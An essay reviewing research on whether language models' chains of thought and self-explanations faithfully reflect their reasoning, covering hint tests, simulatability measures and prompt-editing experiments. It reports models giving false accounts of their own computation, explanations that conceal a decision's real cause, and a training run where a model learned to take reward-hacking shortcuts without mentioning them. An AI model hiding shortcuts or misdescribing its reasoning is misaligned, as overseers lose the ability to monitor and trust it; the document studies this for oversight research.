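In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, posted in December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava objected that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network, so the chain may be accurate but incomplete. They were responding to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, and they offered three kinds of evidence, mostly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

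First, Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests to the chains that had failed the hint test. One of these, Filler Tokens, replaces a chain with dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint. By this test, the chains in those cases had contributed to the answer.

They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, this probability reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. Even a low rate of mentions per chain could produce the 90% figure. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would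 include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a user normally sees only one chain. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

The third argument is the most interesting. Zaman and Srivastava separated the effect of the hint into two parts. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a chain of thought. Then

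direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

where the "hinted chain" is one the model wrote after seeing the hint but which does not mention it. The indirect effect measures how far this chain moves the model towards the hinted answer when the hint itself is absent. With the professor hint, it was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chain was therefore not just a story that the model told after settling on an answer.

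This seems right but incomplete, because a chain of thought can influence the answer without showing why the chain took the form it did. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to collect arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to choose B. The arguments did cause the answer, but a reader would not learn that the model would have argued for something else without the remark. The dispute is partly about what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain to include every internal computation, but they do require it to include all the critical causes, and something that reverses the answer is surely one of those. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

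### A false description and a training accident

Some explanations are wrong as well as incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, in which one part responded to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding column by column and carrying the one. Its training data presumably contained many descriptions of the school method but none of the model's own method. Such tracing gives much more direct evidence than a hint test, but it takes so much work that researchers have mostly applied it to single examples.

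Training can also make a chain of thought less faithful. Developers often penalize a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. If the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which this happened. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

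In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This is one small run, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the penalty affected the reasoning by accident, and cite the result as a reason Google does not penalize its models' reasoning. Anthropic has made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes.

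## Whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model

An explanation that omits one cause of an answer may still describe others correctly. Researchers can test this by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. An observer should then expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and can run the model to check. An explanation's simulatability is the accuracy of these predictions. Lyu and colleagues consider this a sensible test of faithfulness, since a more faithful explanation should contain more information about how the model decides. Observers can often guess right without an explanation, so researchers usually measure how much the explanation improves their accuracy.

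The test can miss false explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said that it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school. An observer who believed this would still predict the model's sums correctly, because the school method gives the same answers.

### Label leakage and human observers

Researchers can derive predictions from some explanations without an observer. If the explanation is a short list of rules, they can apply the rules to new inputs. If it consists of importance scores, they can add up some of the scores and compare the total with a threshold. Lyu and colleagues think this is the most rigorous form of the test, but an explanation in ordinary prose needs a person or another model to interpret it.

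Their main worry about such observers is label leakage, where an explanation gives away the output that the observer is supposed to predict. Suppose a model answers "Why do people go hiking?" with "enjoy nature", and explains that people go hiking to enjoy nature. An observer who reads this can name the model's answer but learns nothing about how the model chose it. An explanation that hiking means going for long walks, often in the country, would be more informative. A measure called REV gives the second explanation a higher score because it counts only the information that an explanation adds to the question and the answer.

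Leakage is harder to prevent when the observer is a model, which might learn that a certain punctuation mark tends to accompany a certain label. Researchers can't discard every explanation that leaks, because it is hard to explain, for example, why two sentences contradict each other without using a word such as "not". Hase and colleagues (2020) therefore scored leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and averaged the two results, although this helps little if nearly all the explanations leak. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) gave the observer explanations only during training, then tested its predictions on new inputs without them.

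Leakage is easier to control with human observers, but their predictions depend on the explanation's plausibility as well as its faithfulness. If people predict the model's output wrongly, the explanation may be unfaithful, or they may have found it confusing or unconvincing. People also find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer. If the model is usually right, someone could ignore the explanation, answer the question themselves and still predict the model well. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend the test only without human observers.

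Researchers have judged similarity-based methods mostly by whether people approve of the explanations. The earliest of these methods, which Caruana and colleagues described in 1999, explains an output by showing the input's nearest neighbours among the training examples, much as a doctor might justify a diagnosis by citing past cases. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) let the neighbours' labels determine the output, but they evaluated the explanations only by comparing some examples with human intuition about which words mattered. Rajagopal and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that shows similar phrases from its training data, and people rated its explanations more understandable and trustworthy than those of several other methods. The researchers also measured simulatability with human observers, but reported only the relative improvement, so it is hard to tell how faithful the explanations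 were. Even an accurate list of neighbours shows only which examples the model treats as alike, not why it does so or which words in the input made the difference.

### Measuring the gain from self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a prediction test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short description, for example of a patient or an employee, answered a yes-or-no question about it and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a counterfactual, usually another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, saw both descriptions and the first answer, and predicted the first model's answer to the counterfactual, once with the explanation and once without it.

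This design greatly reduces label leakage. The predictor already knows the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that only repeats it gives no advantage.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because the explanations eliminated a third of the errors. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

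The choice of counterfactuals matters. Many earlier tests created them by inserting random words, which can produce strange sentences, or by changing only one feature at a time. Counterfactuals can also differ so much from the original input that a faithful explanation is not enough to predict the model's answer. Suppose a model states that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what the model would take the bill to weigh, which a faithful explanation of the first answer need not include.

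Across 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals, explanations made predictors more accurate for all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family scored higher than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

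An explanation might help simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. For Qwen 3, the gain in prediction was 34.2% with its own explanations and 31.2% with the others. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was consistent, but another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge.

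Some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading, and found that they made up about 5 to 15% of the total, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Neither model's explanation gave a reader any reason to suspect that sex mattered.

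Unlike that example, misleading explanations generally did not suggest a hidden social bias. When models estimated people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the counterfactual changed education or occupation, but changing race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

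### Fading hints and random answers

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop being useful as models improve, because more capable models should switch to the hinted answer less often. They expect prediction tests to remain useful, since even a perfect model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes. This forecast seems sound, though hint tests still produced results for all 12 open-weight models that Young tested in 2026.

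Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A single run is therefore weak evidence, since a changed answer to a counterfactual may be due to chance.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much randomness in a model's answers lowers its score. They ran two models many times on every counterfactual and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. This score is an upper bound, because nobody can predict random variation. It was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for only 22 of the 64 points by which Qwen fell short of a perfect score, and 9 of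 the 65 for Gemma.

The rest isn't necessarily due to unfaithfulness, because stronger predictors might have extracted more from the same explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models can also react to trivial changes to the input, such as a missing comma, which repeated runs don't measure. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had identified a prompt as a possible test, in which case it may behave differently than in ordinary use.

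### Causes found by editing prompts

Mayne and colleagues used structured records with yes-or-no answers, which are unlike most conversations with a chatbot. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 flag anything odd. An agent running on the same model then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred in new responses to each version.

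One user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that included a function, randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were evidently a major cause. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

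These experiments show which edits matter without anyone having to plant a shortcut. They identify causes in the prompt but do not show what happens inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, not on the agent's written explanations, because many of those probably contain errors or miss important causes.

They then tested three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into features with short labels. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted, with or without one of these tools, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

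None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

The tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word, and asked an investigator to discover it. The secret word may show up in the activations but appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. In the randomNum case, the cause is already visible in the prompt, and the predictor has to work out whether it affected the answer. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Success with implanted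 quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool can distinguish what a model uses from what it only encodes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded methods that alter them, because altering activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

### Training models to explain themselves

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source and hint tests, which were not in their training. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the same transcripts but had not been trained for the task.

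Training them to write explanations worked less well. The larger model became better at attributing its answers to hints, but the smaller one did not. In other cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident but often wrong claims about the effects of particular edits.

Karvonen and colleagues also found no evidence that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own and each other's behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is in tension with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues reported. Both results may be right, since the tests differ and Karvonen and colleagues used only small, specially trained models. A model could also explain its own answers slightly better because the same tendencies shape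 its answers and its explanations, without observing its internal state.

Results on questions with planted hints can make such training look more effective than it is. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found an improvement of 35 percentage points on such questions but, as Karvonen and colleagues report, only 2 points in a more general setting. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning an inserted phrase only if it had changed the answer. This raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.664, but the gain transferred poorly between random words and statements of the user's opinion.

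*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) reports better transfer between styles of explanation. The researchers hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a small model's label, then trained the model to name that word. On one sentiment task, the share of named words whose removal changed the label rose from 12% to 30%. Training in one style, such as naming the word, also improved explanations in other styles, such as rewriting the sentence to reverse the label. However, the training examples and the test both depended on hiding or replacing words, so the model may have learned to pass the test without its explanations becoming more faithful in other respects.

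### How much people rely on explanations

People often rely on explanations without any such test. Lyu and colleagues take the over-trust that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 as evidence that an explanation may cause over-trust whatever it contains. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes later studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on language models, while expressions of uncertainty reduced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

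The plausibility of an explanation can sometimes help a user decide whether to accept an answer. Ye and Durrett (2022) found that explanations people rated as plausible were more likely to accompany correct predictions, but this is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Researchers also rely on explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify what each claimed about interpretability. It classified 217 of them as having a method or safety argument that depends on the chain of thought faithfully describing the model's reasoning. The proportion was higher in some fields where mistakes can cause serious harm, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots.

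The overall count may be too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 that it had placed in this group. At the overall rate, it would have placed only about 22 of the 100 there. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought within a method, for example to reward a model during training, but did not explicitly claim that the chains explained the model. The figures for medicine and robots are more reliable because the researchers checked them further by hand, though they cover few papers.
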